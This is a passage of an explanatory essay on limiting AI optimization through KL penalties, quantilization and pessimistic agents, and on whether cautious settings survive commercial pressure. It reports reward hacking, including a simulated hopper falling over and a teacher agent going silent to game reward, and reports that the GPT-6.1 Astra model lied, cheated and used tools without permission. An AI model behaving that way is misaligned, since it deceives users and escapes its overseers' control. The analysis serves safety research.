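where P₀(t) is the reference's probability of exceeding t. Suppose P₀(t) is 1/t³ and c is 10. At t = 1,000, the agent exceeds the threshold in 1% of runs, at about 0.15 nats. At t = 1 million, it does so in one run in 100,000, at about 0.0003 nats. Both policies gain at least 10 points, so the agent can keep the gain while making the divergence as small as it likes. If P₀(t) were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same gain would take about 10 nats at either threshold.

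If almost all the extra reward is error, these policies are no more useful than the reference policy. But Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering β towards zero raises true utility without limit when the error and true utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper bound.

They then examined two open reward models, whose rewards looked light-tailed, and searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable under the reference that using it in 1% of answers would take 13.35 nats, and doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it doesn't rule out heavier tails.

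Light tails alone can't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors there weren't independent of quality, because answers that exploit the proxy may also have features that people dislike. They also note that the zero-divergence policies aren't the only ones with high reward, so training might not find them. They think the failure is more likely when developers cap the divergence or adjust β to meet a target, because the agent can then gain more from severe exploits than from good answers.

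Bounding the reward prevents this failure but can introduce another. If the designers of a stock-trading agent clipped its profits and losses to a fixed range, the agent would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both fell outside that range.

### Quantilization

A quantilizer ranks the actions a reference policy might take by task score and picks at random from the top fraction q. At q = 0.1, it behaves like the reference on its best 10% of runs. At q = 1, it imitates the reference, and as q approaches zero, it chooses the highest-scoring action that the reference ever takes. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the method. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem the method addresses with an AI that has to make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash.

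The safety guarantee takes two lines to prove. A quantilizer discards some of the reference's actions and scales up the rest by at most 1/q, so its probability Q(a) of any action is at most D(a)/q, where D(a) is the reference's probability. For any harm c(a) that is never negative,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the reference's for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. The designer doesn't need an impact measure, and q doesn't depend on the units of reward.

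Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, shows how the reference's record can guide the choice of q. Suppose the reference causes an average hidden loss of k per run, and the task score never understates true performance. A quantilizer's true performance is then at least its average task score minus k/q. For the reference in the paperclip example, the best q depends on how bad the once-in-a-million catastrophe is, on the scale where the highest task score is 1:

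| q | Average task score | Guarantee if the loss is 10,000 | If 50,000 | If 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 | −0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.36 | −0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −2.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | −0.30 | −4.3 | −29.3 |

With a loss of 10,000, a q of 0.1 gives the best guarantee, because the good plan makes up the top 10% of the reference's behaviour. With a loss of 50,000, the best q is 0.5. With a loss of 300,000, imitation has the best guarantee of the four, but that guarantee is negative, so an agent that does nothing would be better if doing nothing is harmless.

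If the task score might instead understate performance, Carey shows that a quantilizer no longer has the best guarantee. When hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either plain optimization or plain imitation has a better guarantee. When neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game. Each had a misleading reward. The hopper, for example, was rewarded for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner maximized that reward by falling over. Quantilizers had better true performance than the ordinary learner on all three tasks. They did substantially better than imitation only on the hopper, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Carey had 3,835 recorded runs for the hopper, 901 for the car and 380 for pinball, so the top 1% contained about 38, 9 and 4 runs.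 A small q may therefore leave too few runs to learn from.

The limit also weakens when an agent quantilizes each decision separately. Three decisions in a row at q = 0.01, or twenty at q = 0.5, can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by about a million. To keep the guarantee, the designer has to apply q to the whole course of action, which is harder because there are far more courses of action than single actions to sample from.

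A very small q may also fail to improve on the reference. Kwa and colleagues studied systems that accept only outcomes whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the proxy's error is independent of true utility and has a heavy enough tail, average true utility returns to the reference's average as the threshold rises, because error explains the high scores of nearly all the accepted outcomes.

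### The same distance from the reference, different risks

Suppose a reference policy causes a disaster once in a million runs, and the disaster earns the highest reward. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in 10,000 runs. A KL budget is much weaker. The divergence needed to raise the probability to one half is

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{10^{-6}} + \tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{1-10^{-6}} \;\approx\; 6.56 - 0.35 \;\approx\; 6.2 \text{ nats}.$$

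This is only slightly more than the divergence of best-of-1,000 sampling. The quantilizer's divergence from its reference is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. An agent limited only by a KL budget of 4.6 nats could cause the disaster in 38% of runs. To hold the disaster to one run in 10,000, the budget would have to be below about 0.0004 nats, which allows hardly any useful change.

The two limits differ because KL is an average of logarithms, while a quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become. Making a disaster a hundred times as likely adds only 4.6 to its logarithm, and the average weights that logarithm by how often the disaster happens. Best-of-n sampling has a limit similar to the quantilizer's, because it picks one of n draws from the reference and so can make a disaster at most n times as likely.

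A fixed β is safer than a KL budget if the reward has known bounds. With rewards between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so the optimal policy takes no action more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as often as the reference. At β = 0.217, that factor is 100, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. A designer who adjusts β to reach a chosen divergence loses this limit, because β may then fall to any value. The limit also applies only to the exact optimal policy, which training may not reach.

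### Penalizing changes in the states an agent visits

KL regularization usually compares the agent's actions with the reference's, but a small change in actions can have large consequences. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and copies its reference in all but one. Early in the run, it makes a choice that the reference makes only once in 1,000 runs, and that choice sends it to a different site for the rest of the run. The average divergence is only about 0.007 nats per action, even though the agent spends nearly all its time somewhere the reference rarely goes.

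*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes comparing occupancy measures instead, which record how often a policy visits each state and what it does there. It also replaces KL with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence,

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x \frac{P(x)^2}{Q(x)} - 1.$$

For the agent at the other site, the KL divergence between the states visited is about 6.9 nats, while the χ² divergence is about 1,000, because χ² grows with the ratio of the probabilities and not with its logarithm. In the disaster example, the three limits compare as follows:

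| Limit on the agent | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 0.01% |
| χ² divergence of a q = 0.01 quantilizer (99) | About 1% |
| KL divergence of a q = 0.01 quantilizer (4.6 nats) | About 38% |

In each of several test environments with rewards that agents could exploit, regularizing occupancy gave better true performance than regularizing actions. True performance also tended to depend less on the exact strength of the penalty with χ² than with KL. This matters to a designer who can't tune the strength closely because they can't measure true performance.

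The theory also gives a formula for the strength. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, states it as

$$\sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy and r is its correlation there with the true reward. This is the standard deviation of the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. A policy with a given χ² divergence can inflate the average of that part by at most this amount times the square root of the divergence. If the gain in proxy reward is larger, the true reward must have improved too.

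With σ = 1, the strength is 0.14 for a correlation of 0.99, 0.44 for 0.9 and 0.87 for 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9 and a divergence of 99, the proxy reward must rise by more than 4.3 to guarantee any true improvement. The formula adjusts to the units of reward. A designer could estimate the correlation, r, by having people score a sample of the reference's behaviour.

Such a sample will probably miss rare disasters. Suppose true reward normally has a variance of 1, and a once-in-a-million disaster has a true reward of −1,000. Including the disaster doubles the variance, which would cut a measured correlation of 0.9 to about 0.64 and raise the required strength from 0.44 to 0.77. A sample of 10,000 runs has a 1% chance of including the disaster, so a designer would probably set the strength too low.

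### When the reference only imitates a trusted policy

Designers rarely have the trusted policy itself. They have records of what people did, and they regularize the agent towards a model that predicts this behavior. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that using a model in place of the trusted policy can remove most of the protection.

Suppose a person would never take some action, but a model with little relevant data gives it a 5% chance. The person's divergence from the model is only 0.05 nats, so the model counts as a good imitation. An agent that copies the model exactly takes the action 5% of the time, so it has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person. Training keeps the person's divergence from the model small, but this doesn't ensure that an agent close to the model is close to the person.

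More data helps little in Cohen and colleagues' theory. An ideal Bayesian imitator considers every computable account of how the person behaves, including one in which the person acts normally until some event and then does whatever maximizes the agent's reward. If the event has never happened, no amount of past data counts against this account. If the account takes 20 more bits to describe than the normal one, an agent can follow it after the event with a divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats. The agent only has to wait for a simple event that hasn't happened before. As data accumulates, the simplest such event becomes more complex, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit, so a safe KL budget hardly grows either.

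Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral as both the reference and the environment. Their agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, so that the student also said nothing. The first few silences used much of the budget, but Mixtral then predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of it. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent did the same, but less consistently.

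A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have such a teacher. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, chose the unoptimized model over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same 20-nat total, the agent was silent even more often, although its divergence per word was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit total divergence rather than divergence per word.

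In the experiment, Cohen and colleagues also ran into a familiar difficulty with fixed weights. They first tried a constant KL penalty on each token, but it stopped restraining the agent once the agent found a rewarding enough strategy. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never started to learn. They then switched to a budget and increased it gradually during training.

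Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person gives it. If the true model is among these, the imitator's probability for an action is never higher than the person's, so an agent within a KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person. The imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help.

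The strength setting is how plausible a model must be for the imitator to include it. A looser standard brings in more models, so the imitator is more likely to include the true one but asks for help more often. The chance of asking falls toward zero over time, but the proven limit still allows the total number of requests to grow as the two-thirds power of time, so an agent that runs a thousand times as long might need a hundred times as much help. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large language model.

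### Pessimism about the world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply pessimism to the agent's beliefs about its environment. Their agent has many models of the world and a probability for each, which it updates as it learns. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level, then picks the policy with the best worst-case reward among them. The setting is this level of coverage, κ. (Cohen and Hutter call it β.)

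Suppose the paperclip agent has three models, with probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and expects these rewards:

| Plan | Model A (90%) | Model B (8%) | Model C (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested process | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Good plan | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Modest plan | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

At κ = 0.85, the agent considers only model A and chooses the untested process. At κ = 0.95, it also considers model B and chooses the good plan, with a worst case of 0.6. At κ = 0.99, it considers all three models and chooses the modest plan, with a worst case of 0.35. An agent that averaged over the models would choose the untested process.

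A pessimistic agent tends to avoid anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which can be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate the mentor's reward. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value plus a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Suppose the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2 and the mentor's estimated reward is 0.6. At κ = 0.99, the agent's worst-case value is 0.35, so it has a 12.5% chance of deferring, which happens when the margin is below 0.25. At κ = 0.95, its worst-case value is 0.6, so it acts for itself.

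The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, other than through an action the mentor selects, is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\kappa}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where w(μ) is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true model of the world. The proof uses a second model, which matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant $c_E$ is the second model's initial probability divided by the true model's. While E hasn't happened, both models make the same predictions, so the evidence can't separate them and the ratio stays fixed. If κ is high enough, the agent keeps the second model in its set. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers. The same kind of hypothesis that lets a KL-regularized agent misbehave after a new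 event makes a pessimistic agent avoid causing one.

This protection covers disasters that the designers can't describe and that nobody would recognize at once, but κ may have to be extremely high. If the true model starts with a probability of 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, holding the chance of failure to 1% requires a κ of 0.9999999. A κ of 0.95, which sounds cautious, gives no guarantee. Even if a long period under the mentor's control raised the true model's probability to 0.5, κ would still have to be 0.999995. $c_E$ is also smaller for events that are harder to describe, and the designer doesn't know which disaster to plan for.

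Cohen and Hutter also prove that, for any κ below 1, the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and its chance of deferring falls to zero, but they give no limit on how long this takes. A higher κ doesn't simply make the agent copy the mentor. If the mentor flipped a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads earned twice as much reward, the agent would choose heads more than half the time in the long run.

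The method doesn't protect against a kind of harm that has already happened, or stop a mentor from causing disasters. The agent's set of models must also include the true one. Including every computable model would satisfy this requirement, but no real computer could then run the agent.

### Which anchor is available?

Each setting has a meaning only in relation to something the designer already trusts.

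| Method | What the setting controls | What the designer must trust | Too cautious | Too bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty | Reward lost per unit of impact (λ) | A baseline and an impact measure | Does nothing | Maximizes the task reward |
| KL regularization | Reward lost per nat (β), or a budget in nats | A reference policy | Copies the reference | Maximizes over anything the reference might do |
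| Quantilization | Share of the reference's behaviour to choose from (q) | A reference policy and an estimate of its harm | Copies the reference | Takes the best-scoring action the reference ever takes |
| Pessimism | Share of belief to plan for (κ) | A set of world-models and a mentor | Defers often and avoids anything new | Relies on its most probable model |

A harmless baseline is available when people can stop the work safely. A newly designed chemical plant can usually stay shut, but there are no records of people running it on which to base a reference policy. A car at speed has no harmless baseline, but there are extensive records of people driving, so a designer could use a reference policy instead.

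The designer also needs to know how often the reference policy causes harm. It takes 3 million harmless runs to show that the policy's disaster rate is below one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can multiply that rate by up to 100, so its own rate is only guaranteed to be below one in 10,000. To guarantee one in a million, the reference policy would need a rate below one in 100 million, which would take about 300 million harmless runs to show. Records of ordinary office work or driving might be that large, but records of scientific research are not.

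A reference policy is least useful for tasks that people can't yet do. A quantilizer never takes an action that its reference never takes, and Cohen and colleagues accept that tying a superhuman agent to human-like behaviour may limit what it could achieve. Impact penalties allow new plans if the measured impact is small, and pessimism allows them if every model in the set predicts a good result.

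A trusted set of models is realistic for a narrow system that engineers understand well, such as a motor whose friction and load lie within known ranges. For an agent acting in the wider world, designers might use several separately trained models instead. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models may all miss the same danger, and planning for the worst of them would then not reveal it.

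## Do cautious settings survive commercial and user pressure?

A company that launches an agent with a safe penalty weight can still lower the weight later. None of the companies discussed below describes an impact penalty in a deployed system, and no frontier AI system is known to have one. The evidence on whether cautious settings last is therefore by analogy, from the permission settings of coding agents and from companies' policies on when to train and release models.

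People see a cautious agent refuse work or interrupt its user every day, but they rarely see the harm it avoids. Suppose a looser setting would earn a company an extra \$12 million a year but bring a 2% annual chance of an accident that costs \$1 billion. The expected loss is \$20 million a year, so loosening is a bad decision. Yet the company would have an 82% chance of going ten years without an accident, and the looser setting would look better that whole time. If outsiders bore half the loss, the company's own expected loss would be only \$10 million a year, and loosening would be profitable for it.

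Competitors also change what customers expect, which is a problem for a designer who lowers the penalty weight λ until the agent is useful. If a competitor's agent raises the standard above what any of the company's own harmless plans can reach, no safe value of λ will meet it. The competitor's agent may have a better harmless plan, but the company can't get that plan by changing λ.

### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

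*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competitive pressure as a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

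A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 it doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The paper looks for Nash equilibria, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers s by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth se, so it gains εse/μ. But it also makes its own AI riskier in the races it would have won anyway, which loses it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

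$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. At μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
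|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk in every column. Information about capabilities raises it, because a team that knows its capability is low cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that can see a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a large group is unlikely to consist entirely of weak teams. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

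Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out unequal enmity, fuzzy information and the gradual course of a real race. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a forum page, objects that teams need some safety for their AI to be effective in practice, and suggests adding a government regulator to the model. The objection holds for everyday reliability, since a coding agent that keeps deleting its users' files will lose customers. It is weaker for rare or delayed disasters, which customers can't observe when they choose a product.

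The model also has the teams choose simultaneously, which leaves no role for public pledges. Suppose that μ = 1, neither team knows any capability, and one of two hostile teams could bind itself to total safety. The other team would then win with probability 1 − s²/2 and would do best with s ≈ 0.82, the value that maximizes s(1 − s²/2). The risk of disaster would fall from 50% to 12%. The pledging team would also benefit, because its chance of a safe win would rise from one in four to one in three. These benefits depend on the other team believing the pledge.

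### Users who stop checking

Users can loosen a cautious setting too. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the prompts by isolating the agent in a sandbox, which is safe but takes effort to maintain, or by turning off all permission checks, which is unsafe in most situations.

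*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study that The Greek Courier reposted, found that experienced users increasingly let Claude Code run without manual approval. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, automatic approval was about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions and above 40% among those with 750 or more. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time versus 5% for newer users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something seems unusual.

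These users seem to have replaced checking in advance with watching as the agent works. This may be a better use of their attention, but interrupting the agent doesn't help if it has already run an irreversible command. According to the study, some users may only have been adjusting a strict default to suit their preferences. People who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

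Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, users were approving 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Users were more critical of larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October, it announced the same change for most Claude apps. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks any that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

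Anthropic's tests suggest that removing the prompts made the agent safer, even though it looks like a loosening. The company hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so using both checks would have stopped 89.6%.

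Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Both comparisons come from the company that sells the product. The testers in the experiment weren't working on their own projects, and users in the real sessions may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work. Even so, the large gap in the experiment shows that a strict setting may give little protection once people approve requests by habit. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

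### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible company would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy concedes that this hasn't happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive similarly told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing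 ahead".

Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for later levels. The company could have kept the pledge by defining those safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

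Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. They add that the pledge was weaker than it looked, because an escape clause let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones.

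Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the revision loosened only its plans for more capable models. The old policy set strict future requirements that Anthropic could relax if competitors didn't match them. The new one sets weaker requirements that Anthropic strengthens if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund worry that this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They still prefer an honest statement of the constraints to a pledge that the company wouldn't keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that other observers consider the change a broken commitment and now place little value on any such promise.

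In the racing model, one team's binding pledge lowered the overall risk, which seems to contradict Anthropic's argument. But the model leaves out the good that a careful company can do only while it stays near the front, and Anthropic's argument relies on that good. The model's result also holds only if rivals believe the pledge, and they had little reason to believe one with an escape clause.

The new policy replaces some of the old requirements with public goals that the company grades itself on. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one of these goals almost three months early. The goal was a better method of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

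### Companies that held back

Companies have also delayed releases for safety. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and reporting its work to users. OpenAI announced the cancellation the day before its annual developer conference, when it had a strong commercial reason to present a new model.

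GPT-6.1 Astra's fault was closely connected to what made it useful. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that OpenAI designed it to keep going when it met an obstacle, and that in tests it sometimes tried to use tools or services without proper permission. OpenAI gave up a more capable product because it was less cautious, which is strong evidence that a company can resist pressure to make its models less cautious.

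It is weaker evidence that companies will do so without prompting, because the harm was unusually visible: OpenAI's agents had recently accessed US government sites and an Australian health database without authorization. Origo adds that OpenAI may train the underlying model further and use it in later products.

Two months later, Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, for its next system. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the delay, from November to January, would give the company time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had caused it. He called six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up almost half of a three-month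 lead.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it paused the general release of new advanced models. Its revised policy didn't oblige it to take either step on its own, so dropping the pledge to pause didn't mean the company would never pause.

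Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, shortly before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay happened, because Anthropic had already disclosed one in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

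### Outside rules, liability and cheaper caution

A minimum standard for every developer would reduce the competitive incentive to cut safety. In the race between two hostile teams at μ = 1, requiring s to be at least 0.9 would lower the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%. Each team would still win half the time, so complying would not reduce either team's chance of winning. This may explain why a company would support rules for all developers even if it won't adopt such limits alone.

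Amodei has called for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators with employee-like access to companies. Mathur reports that regulators could then block a model's training or release if they judged the risk unacceptable. This would be a large change from Anthropic's current policy. Williams and Freund note that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that the policy requires outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances.

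An auditor of an impact-penalized agent would have to fix the reward scale and the impact measure as well as λ, because λ's effect depends on the units of reward and impact. The auditor would also have to check all three again whenever the agent became able to find new plans.

Testing behaviour avoids the problem of units. The safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode's classifier, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. When Apollo tested it again, including with attacks Anthropic had never seen, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Such tests can hold a company to a standard, but they cover only the kinds of harm the testers think of.

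Legal duties are harder to drop than voluntary policies. California, New York and the European Union already require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but that requirement alone doesn't stop a company from weakening its framework. Companies also try to shape the laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi judged a leaked draft bill from Anthropic not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* describes Amodei as presenting his later proposals as a minimum and opposing broadly overriding state law.

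Liability would make a company bear more of the harm it causes. In the racing model, suppose the winner loses an extra L if its AI causes a disaster. For two hostile teams that don't know their capabilities, at μ = 1, the equilibrium becomes

$$s = \frac{0.5 + 1.5L}{1 + L}.$$

The risk falls from 50% with no liability to 17% at L = 0.5, and to zero at L = 1, where the penalty equals the value of success. Real liability is limited by what a company can pay and what a court can prove. It could discourage an agent from deleting customers' databases, but it would do much less to prevent a catastrophe that bankrupted the company or left no functioning courts.

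Teams will be more cautious, even without enforcement, if precautions slow them down less. Halving the slowdown from each precaution would have the same effect in the model as doubling μ. At μ = 2, the two hostile teams would voluntarily choose total safety. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

Auto mode is a practical example, since it caught more dangerous commands than people did while interrupting them less. Anthropic says that its team and enterprise customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes, though this may be partly because the most enthusiastic developers adopted it first. Making caution less burdensome also encourages people to give agents more work, and small harms can add up across tasks. But if the experiment's results hold in ordinary use, agents in auto mode would have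 to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as agents under manual review for the same number to get through.
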